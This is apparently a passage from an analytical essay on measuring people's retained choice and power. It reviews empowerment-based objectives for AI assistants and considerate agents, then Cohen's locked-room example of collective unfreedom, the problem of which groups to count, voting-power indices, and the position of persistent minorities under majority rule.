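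This weakness doesn't show up on the grids because nobody in them can gain much. In three moves a person can end up on at most 25 squares, which limits empowerment to about 4.6 bits. On the hallway grid, harming the bystander also gave the user nothing that stepping aside wouldn't have. A sum is enough to rule out such pointless harm. But a user whose options grew from a thousand to a billion would gain about 20 bits, which under a plain sum would outweigh 19 other people each losing their last choice between two outcomes.

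Counting one bystander's options still leaves out everyone else's. Yang and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what actions each one could take.

### Earlier attempts to count other agents

The idea of helping others by widening their choices predates these experiments. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to maximise the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The helper had no information about the leader's goal. In one test it learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, so the leader could walk through and get an apple.

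In another test, the apple was at the closed end of a corridor. With some settings, including a short look-ahead, the helper stood at the entrance and kept the leader out. A corridor offers few moves, so keeping the leader out protected its choice by the helper's measure, even though it blocked the only thing the leader wanted. Looking further ahead fixed the problem.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested their method in a game of tag, where three helpers learned to protect the leader by blocking its pursuers. The objective gave no weight to the pursuers' choices. That is reasonable in tag, but the objective does not distinguish a pursuer from a passer-by who happens to be in the way.

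A smaller test did include two recipients. Each round, the helper had one unit of each of three resources to hand out. One recipient used only the first and second, and the other only the second and third. When the helper maximised the recipients' choice, about 8% of their attempts to consume something failed, compared with 34% when it handed out resources at random. A helper trained on what the recipients actually wanted also had a failure rate of about 8%. This is encouraging, but the recipients could conflict over only one of the three resources.

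The agent in *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead pursues a task of its own, but its reward also includes an estimate of how well others will do, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In one experiment, two agents each needed the only key to a factory. An agent lost one point for each step, and 100 more if it never got the key. The first agent's weight on its own reward was fixed at 1.

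| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight to the second, it left with the key. Returning the key would have lost the first agent 1 point and spared the second a loss of 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first. A very small weight can therefore prevent a very large harm to the other agent, provided that the formula includes that agent.

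Alamdari and colleagues also compared ways of combining several agents' prospects. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the others. If it maximises their average prospects, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it considers the worst case, it puts the doll where the agent furthest from it has the shortest walk. Under a third rule, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would leave one of the others worse off.

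The third rule is unusual because it gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. One agent's gain therefore can't offset another's loss, although a gain to the acting agent still can. The rule also compares each agent with its own starting point, so it shows who lost what, which an anonymous score such as the one Heitzig and Potham propose can't do. But the rule gives the acting agent no reason to help somebody who starts out with very little.

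Giving one person a lot of weight can make someone else worse off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from the earlier paper in which Alice has a flower garden on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that gives Alice no weight walks through her flowers. One that gives her the same weight as itself goes around them. One that gives her ten times that weight loses 50 points by building a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way round too, even though the agent gives him as much weight as itself in all three cases.

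The 2024 paper suggests giving more weight to whoever has the worst prospects, or using a voting method to combine the views within a group. It also describes a version that counts options more directly, by rewarding the agent for the number of tasks others could still begin when it finishes. The main versions require estimates of how much others will value the outcome, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Counting options in bits puts everyone on the same scale, but it does so by ignoring how much they value those options.

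### What the 2026 follow-ups test

Heitzig and Potham's rule is designed to prevent one person's gain from offsetting another's loss of their last choice, so the natural next step would be to test it in a world like Disempower-Grid. Their 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation to a companion paper. For the 2025 version, they trained a robot to increase the power of a single person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without any information about the person's goal. The experiment did not test how the rule handles conflicts between people, because it involved only one person.

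*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also considers one person. It proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give someone influence over things that have no bearing on any of their possible goals. For example, an assistant might have to choose between installing a panel that opens any of four doors and one that sets a lamp to any of a thousand colours. The doors give 2 bits of empowerment and the lamp gives about 10, so the assistant would install the lamp panel even if everything the person might want was behind the doors.

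In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, individual power and a third measure, which captures how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. The measures were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time. Adding bystanders' empowerment to an assistant's objective therefore might not help them much. The assistant could raise a bystander's score by giving them trivial options, such as control over a panel of lamps, while removing an option they needed.

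Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor how much power people keep once a system is in use. Their method uses logs of people's interactions with the system to compare how often they reach their goals with how often they would by chance. But these logs cover the system's users, so they would leave out a bystander who never interacts with it.

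## When each person can leave but not everyone can

A measure that covers both users and bystanders can still overstate what people can do if it counts one opportunity once for every person who could take it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a room with one locked door and a single heavy key on the floor. Whoever carries the key to the door can get out, though nobody does. A gaoler has fitted sensors that let only one person through, after which the door closes and nobody inside can open it again.

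Each of the ten is free to go, because nobody would stand in their way. So all ten have individual exit, but they lack collective exit, meaning they can't all leave. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, which a group suffers with respect to an action if its members can't all perform it. He measured its degree by dividing the largest number of members who could perform the action by the size of the group, so a lower ratio means more collective unfreedom. The ratio in the room is 1/10, and it would be 4/10 if the sensors let four people through.

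Defenders of capitalism had argued that nobody has to remain a worker, since anyone who saves and works hard can open a shop. Cohen was willing to grant that most individual workers could do this. But there are too few openings for all of them, so he still called workers "an imprisoned class".

The social theorist Jon Elster connected such cases with two fallacies. Concluding that everyone can leave because anyone can is the fallacy of composition, and concluding that no particular person can leave because they can't all leave is the fallacy of division. Elster also observed that "such structures pervade social life". John Gray called this observation perceptive in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (1988), though he rejected Cohen's conclusions. For example, any one customer of a bank can empty their account, but the bank doesn't hold enough cash for all of them to do so at once.

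### How adding up exits goes wrong

Suppose the only outcomes are staying and leaving, and we count each person's options assuming the other nine stay. Everyone in Cohen's room then has two options, or 1 bit. The total is 20 options, the mean, median and minimum are all 1 bit, and everyone has the same two options. Ten people in a room with an open door would get the same figures. Adding more inequality aversion doesn't distinguish the two rooms, because nobody in either room has more options than anyone else.

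We can try to repair this by replacing each person's option with a chance of success. Suppose each of the ten independently tries to leave with probability q, and the key goes to a random claimant. Somebody gets out whenever at least one person tries, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − q)^10. Since the ten are in the same position, each has a tenth of that probability of being the one who gets out. Dividing by q gives the chance of success for a person who does try:

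(1 − (1 − q)^10) / (10q)

| Probability that each person tries | Chance of success for someone who tries | Sum of the ten chances | Average number who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is highest when nobody else is trying to leave, even though only one person can ever leave. If the gaoler convinced everyone that the world outside was deadly, q would fall and the sum would rise. A population that had given up on leaving would score highest on a measure like this.

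Each prisoner's figure is reasonable on its own. In *Measuring specific freedom*, Braham (2006) proposed measuring a person's freedom to do a particular thing as the "conditional probability of success", and the formula above has the same form. If we treat every combination of the other nine people's choices as equally likely, q is one half and each prisoner who tries to leave has about one chance in five of getting out. The error is to add the ten figures and read the total as a number of exits.

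Assuming that people decide independently can also overstate each person's chance of leaving. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fire, and all ten people will run for the key if there is one, but nobody will otherwise. Each person tries to leave with probability 0.01, so the formula gives anyone who tries a 96% chance. The true figure is 10%, because whenever one person tries, all ten do. This matters particularly for option value, because people often all learn the same thing while they wait.

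Individual power, as Heitzig and Potham define it, already accounts for such conflicts. If each prisoner might want either to be outside or to stay in, and we ignore delays, their recommended settings give each person about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit when the door is open. But with the inequality parameter ξ at 1, the population score is oddly higher when the key is chained to one named person, so that the other nine can never leave (−3.25), than when it is left on the floor (−3.27). This happens even though the score penalizes inequality, because individual power favors reliable options and a one-in-five chance adds very little. The order reverses if the reliability parameter ζ is lowered from 2 to below about 1.83.

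We could also count the combinations of choices that the ten can carry out together, instead of adding up each person's options. With an open door there are 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits, since each person can stay or leave whatever the others do. In Cohen's room there are 11, or about 3.5 bits, because either nobody leaves or exactly one of the ten does. Counting combinations avoids double counting, but it treats the ten as a single chooser, so the score would be the same if one person chose among all 11 outcomes and the other nine had no choice.

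### Explaining the difference through individuals

Most people would judge that there is less freedom in Cohen's room than in a room that all ten can leave one after another. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Andreas Schmidt asks whether we can make that judgement without treating the group as something more than its members. He defends a view he calls individualism about societal freedom, on which a society's freedom is the aggregate of its members' individual freedom, whatever rule is used to combine them. Most writers on freedom assume this view without arguing for it. To keep both the view and the judgement, we have to find some way in which each prisoner is less free in Cohen's room.

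Ian Carter accepts that a group's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom, and he denies that this sum is a miscount. He distinguishes the number of actions that can happen from the number of freedoms that people can have. Only one person can leave Cohen's room, but ten people can each be free to leave. Carter's *A measure of freedom* (1999) also develops a measure of a person's overall freedom, which counts the combinations of actions the person could perform together and takes account of how likely each combination is to be available. A gunman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either one, but not both.

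Carter's method works well for the workers Cohen had in mind. Someone born without capital has to work harder, go without more and often borrow money to reach a position that a business owner already holds, and is less likely to succeed. The worker therefore has fewer combinations available, and we can record this without mentioning the working class as a group. The method does not help with the room. Nobody there tries to leave, so each prisoner's attempt would be certain to succeed, and the score is the same as if the door were open. Carter's distinction between actions and freedoms is sound, but to find out how many people could be outside by tomorrow, we need the number of departures.

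Under the compossibility view, a stricter definition of individual freedom, you are free to do something only if your doing it leaves others free to do it too. By this standard, no prisoner is free to leave Cohen's room, but all ten are free to leave the open one. Gray objects that this definition makes far too many people unfree. A telephone network cannot carry calls from all its subscribers at once, but nobody concludes that telephones have made them unfree.

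Cohen's ratio can distinguish people who must wait their turn from people who are trapped, provided that we specify how long they have. It seems to face the same objection, since a network with 10,000 subscribers and capacity for 1,000 calls also scores 1/10. But every subscriber can make a call at some point today, so over a whole day the ratio may be 1. In the room it stays at 1/10, because the door closes permanently after the first person leaves. Cohen also accepted that some collective unfreedom is not regrettable.

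Matthew Kramer looks instead at what leaving involves. In the open room, a person can leave without trapping anybody. In Cohen's room, that option is replaced by leaving and trapping nine people. Kramer's measure of freedom depends on the quality of options as well as their number, and he argues that the first option is worth more because being able to act without doing others great harm is valuable. By his measure, each prisoner is therefore less free in Cohen's room, and so is the group. Anyone who only counts options or bits cannot give this reply.

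Schmidt devised a case called Just Sentence to show that Kramer's reply accounts for the harm you would do by leaving but misses the harm that others could do to you. You are locked up with nine convicted criminals. If anyone leaves, the remaining criminals will serve exactly the terms they deserve, but you, who are innocent, will stay in prison for life if you are left behind. You must wait two hours before you may leave, and nobody else leaves during that time. Leaving would not wrong the criminals, since they would serve only the terms they deserve, so your option to leave is no worse. Yet for those two hours, your freedom for the rest of your life depends on whether any of the other nine chooses to leave.

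### Depending on what others choose

Schmidt's own answer draws on republicanism, the tradition in political philosophy that regards people as unfree if they live at the mercy of someone else, even someone kind. In Philip Pettit's version, person A dominates person B to the extent that A has a power to interfere in B's choices that B does not control. Each prisoner has this power over the other nine, because a prisoner who walked out of the door would take away almost everything the others could do.

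The other nine have hardly any control over whether someone leaves. They can't reverse a departure or punish the person who left, and they can prevent one only by leaving first, which would trap everybody else. Schmidt compares this to a woman who can stop a man from humiliating her only by shooting him. Nobody would say that she consents to his behaviour by not shooting. So each person is less free in Cohen's room than in the open one, and we can show this by adding up individuals' freedom. Gray's telephone example is consistent with this, because no single subscriber can block your call and the rest would have to act together to block it.

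That last step depends on when we should credit a crowd with the power to act. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has objected that some group of people could always gang up on any given individual. If that possibility is enough for domination, then everybody is dominated and republican freedom is unattainable. If it isn't enough, it is hard to explain how citizens can control their government, since they too are a large group of people who might coordinate.

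Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, offer a test that avoids both results. A collection of people has an ability only if its members would coordinate if each cared enough about the shared aim. The strangers in a restaurant could in theory join forces to keep you out, but most crowds like this would fail to organise even if everyone wanted it badly. Citizens with elections, parties and a free press can coordinate. Ingham and Lovett also allow us to ignore some extreme motives. If the law punishes kidnapping with a long prison term, only a deranged person would hold a neighbour captive, and we needn't call the neighbour unfree because of that possibility.

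Cohen's room passes this test easily. Any prisoner could trap the other nine without help and would lose nothing by leaving, so a prisoner wouldn't have to be deranged to do it. The domination account is at its strongest here, but it explains only part of what is wrong. Suppose the ten draw lots for the key and a trustworthy guard enforces the result. No prisoner can now trap the others at will, which removes most of the domination between them. But nine people still can't get out, and Cohen's ratio is still 1/10.

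Crowding can also happen without anyone having power over anyone else. After an earthquake, thousands of people phone their relatives at once and most of the calls fail, though the callers neither coordinated nor wanted to block the lines. Pettit holds that people aren't dominated when their freedom depends on what others prefer about unrelated matters, although Schmidt doubts that this distinction always works. Whether or not the callers dominate one another, they have lost an option when they needed it.

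A measure of retained choice therefore has to record two facts about Cohen's room. There are too few exits for everyone to leave, and people are exposed to one another's decisions. More exits would fix the first problem, and a fair and enforceable rule could fix the second without adding exits. Heitzig and Potham's measure reflects the lower chance of getting out, but they note that they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power.

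### Which groups to count

Frank Hindriks rejects Cohen's description of the room altogether. In his view, only a group that can make collective decisions can be free or unfree, and ten people who happen to share a room are not such a group. Vassilicos (2020), in *The Freedom(s) within Collective Agency*, summarises Hindriks's further argument that the greatest possible individual freedom is neither necessary nor sufficient for the freedom of an organised group. An orchestra might be free to tour even if its oboist can't get a visa, because it can hire another oboist. It might also lose its licence to perform while every player remains free to go anywhere.

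These examples concern an organisation leaving as a unit, and Hindriks is right that this requires an organisation. Cohen was asking whether all the members can leave, which we can ask about any ten people. If the prisoners elected a chair and adopted voting rules, Hindriks could then call them unfree as a group, but the door and everyone's prospects of leaving would be unchanged. His restriction to organised groups has more force against claims that humanity as a whole is free to choose its future, because it makes those claims depend on a procedure for deciding, as Chin and colleagues' definition of control does. Ingham and Lovett require less, since they say citizens can control officials even though the people as a whole is not an organised agent.

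Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could measure the power of groups directly, which would avoid having to explain everything through individuals. A group's collective power could be defined by how well it can attain collective goals, and the population score could be based on the power of every group. But the number of groups grows quickly with population. Ten people form 1,023 possible groups, counting each person alone and all ten together, and 33 people form more groups than there are people on Earth.

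In Cohen's room, each of the ten people can leave alone, but none of the 1,013 larger groups can leave together. Treating all these groups alike gives strange results as the number of exits changes.

| People the door lets through | Cohen's ratio | Share of groups whose members could all leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% |
| 9 | 90% | 99.9% |

Two thirds of the possible groups have four, five or six members, so the share of groups that can leave rises sharply as the door begins to admit groups of that size. With nine exits, the share is almost 100%, although one person must stay behind if everybody tries to leave. That person has a weight of one tenth in Cohen's ratio but only one thousandth when groups are counted.

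Counting only the groups that matter requires a way to pick them, and Schmidt argues that nobody has a good one. He calls this the selection problem. One person may belong to a social class, a religious community, a community of hip-hop fans and the set of everyone with the same surname. Individualism's simple answer is that a group's abilities count when they give individuals something they can do. Schmidt's example is a man who wants to skate in a formation team. He can't do it alone, but being able to do it is part of his own freedom, so we needn't count the team's freedom separately.

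Schmidt has other reasons for resisting group freedom. He thinks freedom is valuable because of what it does for individuals, and he recalls Isaiah Berlin's warning that rulers can restrict actual people in the name of a larger collective self. Both are reasons not to let a gain for the group cancel a loss to its members, but they are compatible with recording what a group can do alongside the figures for individuals.

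Ingham and Lovett's test excludes sets of people who could never coordinate, since they have no collective ability to measure, but it doesn't settle how much each remaining group should count. If we give every individual and every organised group equal weight, someone who belongs to a union, a church and three clubs counts six times, once alone and once for each group, while a person who belongs to nothing counts once. People could also raise the score by splitting one club into five clubs with the same members. Counting only a single group of everyone avoids these problems, but it treats humanity as a single chooser again.

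### What people can do only together

The locked room case can also be reversed. Suppose ten people are in a room whose door is so heavy that at least four of them must push to open it. Once open, it stays open. No one can leave without help, but all ten can leave if four of them push. By Cohen's definition, the group has no collective unfreedom, because it is possible for every member to leave.

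The two rooms fail in opposite ways when we work out each person's options as if the others sat still.

| Room | Sum of the ten people's bits | Bits for all ten acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | 10 | 10 |
| Cohen's room | 10 | about 3.5 |
| Heavy door | 0 | 10 |

Adding up individuals' options overstates what the ten can do in Cohen's room and misses everything they can do behind the heavy door. Estimating how others will behave again changes the result. If each person pushes with probability 0.5, someone who pushes has a 91% chance of getting out, which is the chance that at least three of the other nine push too. If each pushes with probability 0.1, the chance drops to about 5%. Other people's attempts to leave raise your chance here but reduce it in Cohen's room, so when people are resigned to staying, the measured chance of leaving falls here instead of rising.

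Any one worker may be able to rise out of the working class, even though all workers can't do so one by one. Carter notes that, according to Marxists, they could still end the class system by acting together. Elections depend on the same kind of collective power, since a few million voters can often remove a government but a single voter almost never can. A survey that asked people only what they could achieve alone would detect very little of this power.

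A group also doesn't automatically gain power when its members do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda for artificial agents that seek influence instead of an external reward, warns that agents who each maximise their own empowerment do not necessarily maximise their joint empowerment. Agents can score well by exchanging arbitrary messages. If each of two agents can choose among 1,024 messages and the other receives them all reliably, each can have 10 bits of empowerment without the pair accomplishing anything. Ten prisoners with good telephones could likewise all score highly without ever opening the heavy door.

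Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied what happens when agents pursue their own empowerment in a shared environment. Their method treats everyone else's actions as noise that reduces an agent's influence over its own future. Each agent adjusts the actions it might take in response to the others, until none can gain influence by changing alone. In a simulation of two pendulums joined by a tendon, agents of similar strength cooperated without a common objective, but when their strengths were unequal, one came to dominate the other. In a simulated flock of 125, agents that each maximised their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Treating others as noise suits Cohen's room better than the heavy door, where you need other people's efforts to get out.

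Braham's work suggests a way to credit individuals with power they hold jointly. He shows that in an important respect "negative freedom is membership of powerful coalitions", where negative freedom means freedom from interference by others. In the heavy door example, each person's freedom to leave consists in belonging to groups of four or more that can open the door. This keeps the accounting individual, with no separate entry for each of the 1,023 groups. But the value of belonging to a coalition depends on whether its other members want what you want. If seven of the ten prefer to keep the door shut, the three who want to leave will remain inside, even though each belongs to hundreds of groups strong enough to open it.

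## Minorities bound by majority decisions

The three people stuck behind the heavy door belong to a group that can get out whenever enough of its members want to. Outvoted citizens are often in a similar position. Their country as a whole has kept its options, since it can change its laws, leaders and alliances, but people who lose every vote can't use any of those options.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

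A vote is decisive if changing it would change the result. In 1946, Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a member's power by the chance of casting a decisive vote, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the measure in 1965. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) explains that the measure treats every combination of the other members' votes as equally likely, as if each of them tossed a fair coin. People don't vote this way, but the assumption isolates the power that comes from the voting rule itself, before we know anything about the voters' opinions.

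Suppose you and four other people decide by simple majority. The other four can vote in 16 ways, and your vote is decisive if they split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16. If all 16 are equally likely, your chance of being decisive is 0.375.

This figure describes a member but not what the five can do together. The sociologist James Coleman tried to capture both. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper published in 1971, proposed three measures:

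- A body's power to act is the share of all possible vote patterns that lead to action.
- A member's power to prevent action is the share of the patterns leading to action in which that member could have stopped it by voting no.
- A member's power to initiate action is the share of the patterns leading to no action in which that member could have brought it about by voting yes.

Five people can vote in 32 ways, and the results depend on how many yes votes the rule requires.

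| Yes votes needed | Patterns that lead to action | Chance of being decisive | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 of 32 | 0.0625 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 of 32 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 6 of 32 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 of 32 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.03 |

Under unanimity, each person has a veto, so nobody can lose anything through a vote they oppose, but the five can hardly ever act. Each step up from a simple majority gives individuals more protection and leaves the group with fewer options.

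A fire alarm is the reverse of a unanimity rule, since any one person can set it off and nobody can prevent it. Each person's chance of being decisive is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from that probability alone whether people can block everything or start anything. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, retells Coleman's example of farmers along a stream. Any one of them can pollute it, but an agreement to stop the pollution would probably need a majority.

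Coleman found that the UN Security Council's voting rules nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it further reduced its power to act. If we ignore abstentions, we can check this by counting the combinations of yes and no votes that pass a motion. The original Council needed seven yes votes out of eleven, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of 2,048 combinations passed, or 2.8%. Today's Council needs nine out of fifteen, again including all five, so 848 of 32,768 pass, or 2.6%. As Leech observes, a veto does not make its holder a dictator. A permanent member can block anything, but its power to initiate action is only about 0.03.

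Unanimity has also often been harsher in practice than it looks in these figures, because a veto protects only people who can safely use it. *Majority Rule*, an encyclopedia article, describes how early assemblies sought everyone's agreement and sometimes got it by shouting down or threatening dissenters.

### Why simple majority does best on average

Members can get their way without being decisive, because the others may happen to agree with them. If votes are independent and either side is equally likely, Napel shows that

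chance of getting one's way = ½ + ½ × chance of being decisive.

In the group of five, members get the outcome they want 69% of the time under simple majority and 53% under unanimity. Unanimity does little better than a coin toss because members who want no change always get it, while those who want change get it only one time in sixteen.

Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Douglas Rae's result that no rule gives members a better average chance of being on the winning side than simple majority. Dubey and Shapley (1979) showed in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* that simple majority also maximises the sum of members' chances of being decisive.

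Gelman (2003) sketches a short proof in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*. For every pattern of votes, more people get their way if the larger side wins, so simple majority also satisfies the most people on average. The formula above then converts the average chance of getting one's way into the average chance of being decisive.

Only the last step depends on the votes being independent. Even if the same people vote together every time, following the larger side still satisfies the most people. But the theorem is about the average member, so it doesn't limit how unequally satisfaction is spread.

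Majority rule counts a mild preference as much as a desperate one. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) consider people who don't yet know which side they will be on or how much they will care. Majority rule serves them best in many settings, but when their preferences are correlated, another rule can sometimes be better for all of them.

### Three voters against two

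If three of the five members always vote together against the other two, they win every vote and the other two never win. The average member therefore gets their way 60% of the time. If the three want action half the time, the group acts as often as before, so its power to act hasn't changed.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure doesn't show the problem, because it gives all five people 0.375 regardless of how they actually vote. We could instead measure who could change the result, given what we know about the others. Any one of the three could reverse it by switching sides, but neither of the two could. This test distinguishes the two groups only because the majority is as small as it can be. If two more people joined the majority, making it five against two, nobody could change the result alone, and all seven would score zero, including the five who always win.

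Voters can also form a majority bloc by agreement. Gelman considers nine voters with independent opinions, each of whom has a 0.273 chance of being decisive under simple majority. If five of them agree to all vote for whatever most of the five prefer, each member's chance rises to 0.375, each outsider's drops to zero, and the average across all nine falls to 0.208. The outsiders still get their way half the time because their opinions happen to match the bloc's, but they have no influence over its decisions.

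If the nine form three blocs of three instead, each member's voting power is 0.25, less than without blocs. Gelman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each voter does better by joining a bloc but all do worse if everyone joins one. He also warns against treating satisfaction as power. If 90% of a committee always votes yes, those members get what they want, but no politician needs to win over any one of them.

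### Do outvoted people have less power?

A persistent minority is a group that loses vote after vote because the same people vote together each time. The lawyer Lani Guinier encountered one in the 1980s in Phillips County, Arkansas. In her 1994 talk *The Tyranny of the Majority*, Guinier recalled that Black residents were 53% of the county's population but only 44% of its electorate, and that people voted almost entirely along racial lines. A Black candidate could lead the first round when white voters were divided, but the rules then required a run-off, in which white voters united behind the remaining white candidate. No Black candidate had won a county-wide office that century.

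One white candidate in Phillips County told a Black rival, Sam Whitfield, that Whitfield was the best qualified, but that he himself couldn't say so publicly and go on living there. Guinier's team challenged the run-off rule and lost, because the judge thought they were challenging democracy itself. She replied with an argument from James Madison that a majority has reason to treat the minority fairly if some of its own supporters might defect and leave it in the minority next time. In Phillips County, 56% of the electorate held all the power and didn't have to worry about such defections.

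Madison's argument is about majorities that look after only themselves. The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks a persistent minority has a complaint even against a well-meaning majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, yet never agree with it on what good treatment is. Everyone has an interest in correcting for other people's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them. A group that never wins can't do either, so the society publicly treats its members as inferiors. Christiano concludes that this undermines the democracy's authority, at least over that minority.

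Arash Abizadeh makes a stronger claim, that each member of a persistent minority has less power than each member of the majority. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh (2021) appeals to "the power of numbers", the power people have when others are disposed to act with them, even if they can't control them. Measuring this power requires giving people some credit for votes on the winning side that weren't decisive. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) develop such a measure in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*. With five voters, a vote on the winning side earns 1 if three people voted that way, ¾ if four did and ⅗ if all five did. A vote on the losing side earns nothing.

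Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, argue that even this measure fails to capture the inequality. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 Black voters who always vote against it. A white voter who votes for it gets credit as one of 2,000,001 winners, while a Black voter who switched sides would get credit as one of 2,000,002. Either would get no credit for voting against it, so the measure gives them almost identical power.

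To avoid this result, we would have to assume that a given white voter would have voted no only if something had changed white opinion in general, in which case all the others would have voted no too. Ingham and Kolodny reject this reasoning with the example of Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when rain is forecast. If Jones hadn't prayed, that would have been because the forecast was dry, and it wouldn't have rained, so the same reasoning would imply that Jones controls the weather.

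They also give a five-voter case in which, by Abizadeh's own measure, a voter who usually loses has more power than one who usually wins. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 usually join them, but side with voter 1 in, say, 40% of votes, so voter 1 loses 60% of the time. Suppose voter 1 favours a proposal. With the others' behaviour held fixed, voter 1's expected credit is 0.4 for voting yes and 0.76 for voting no. The figures for voter 5 are 0.3 and 0.45. Voter 1's figures are higher because voter 1's vote is more often the one that matters.

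Abizadeh does not want his view to require extra votes for libertarians or Bolsheviks who keep losing because few people agree with them. He therefore defines persistent minorities by social position, such as race or language, instead of by opinion. Ingham and Kolodny answer that if his reasoning works for race, it works equally well for a party whose supporters all follow its leaders' instructions.

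Their objections are convincing about single votes. But Ingham and Kolodny agree that the Black voters in their example have a serious complaint, and mention another way to explain it. The white voters as a group can pass or defeat any proposal, while the Black voters can do neither. A measure of retained choice that records only what each person could change alone will miss this. It would also need to record either what organised groups can change or who gets their way over many votes.

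Defenders of majority rule worry that such complaints can justify protecting the wrong minorities. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) accept that no majority should be able to remove basic liberties or rig the democratic process, but they argue that majorities should be able to win elections and pass ordinary laws. They point out that limits on majorities have often benefited powerful groups, such as American slaveholders. In Chile's first election after the Pinochet dictatorship, the centre-left won 22 of the 39 elected Senate seats, but nine senators appointed by the old regime gave its allies control. Levitsky and Ziblatt repeat in *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026), their reply to a critic, that they don't favour unlimited majority rule.

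The political scientist Barry Weingast has argued that democracies need to protect powerful minorities, because people who fear for their property may support a coup, as Chilean landowners did in 1973. Levitsky and Ziblatt respond that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden are among the world's most majoritarian democracies and also among the freest. This is good evidence that majority rule can be stable, but weaker evidence about persistent minorities. Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves credit low inequality and overlapping identities with making politics less threatening, and Phillips County had neither.

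### What the remedies cost the majority

To compare remedies, suppose that the three and the two disagree about every question, and that each side wants change half the time.

| Arrangement | Each of the three gets their way | Each of the two gets their way | Average | How often the group acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 60% | half the time |
| Veto for the two | 50% | 50% | 50% | never |
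| Taking turns, three decisions to two | 60% | 40% | 52% | half the time |
| Separate decisions, where possible | 100% | 100% | 100% | each side acts for itself |

Judged by the average, simple majority beats the veto and taking turns. Judged by the person who does worst, it comes last.

The veto makes both sides equal by preventing any change, which takes every new option away from the majority without giving the minority any. It can still be worth having if the minority mainly needs protection, for example against the seizure of its land. But a veto over everything also covers ordinary laws that threaten nobody's basic rights. Levitsky and Ziblatt object to the filibuster in the US Senate because it lets a partisan minority block such laws permanently, and senators routinely use it to defend that minority's interests.

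Federalism lets groups decide separately by giving regions the final say over some matters. Abizadeh argues that it can serve democratic equality, and Da Silva (2024), in *A(nother) Democratic Case for Federalism*, lists persistent minorities as one of three separate grounds for it. Where the majority and the minority can have different schools or official languages, the majority gives up only its control over other people's lives. Federalism can't help with a decision that has to be the same for everyone, such as whether to go to war. It also works only if the minority lives in one place, and it creates new minorities inside each region. Gerken, in *A New Progressive Federalism*, sees it as a way for minorities to govern locally, but acknowledges that Americans used states' rights to defend slavery and racial segregation.

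Proportional shares give a minority seats in line with its numbers. Guinier preferred cumulative voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may put them all on one candidate. With five seats, any group with more than a third of the voters can guarantee itself two. Black voters in Phillips County made up 44% of the electorate, so they could have elected two members of a five-seat council. Guinier noted that Chilton County, Alabama, used the system and that it helped Republicans as well as Black voters win seats.

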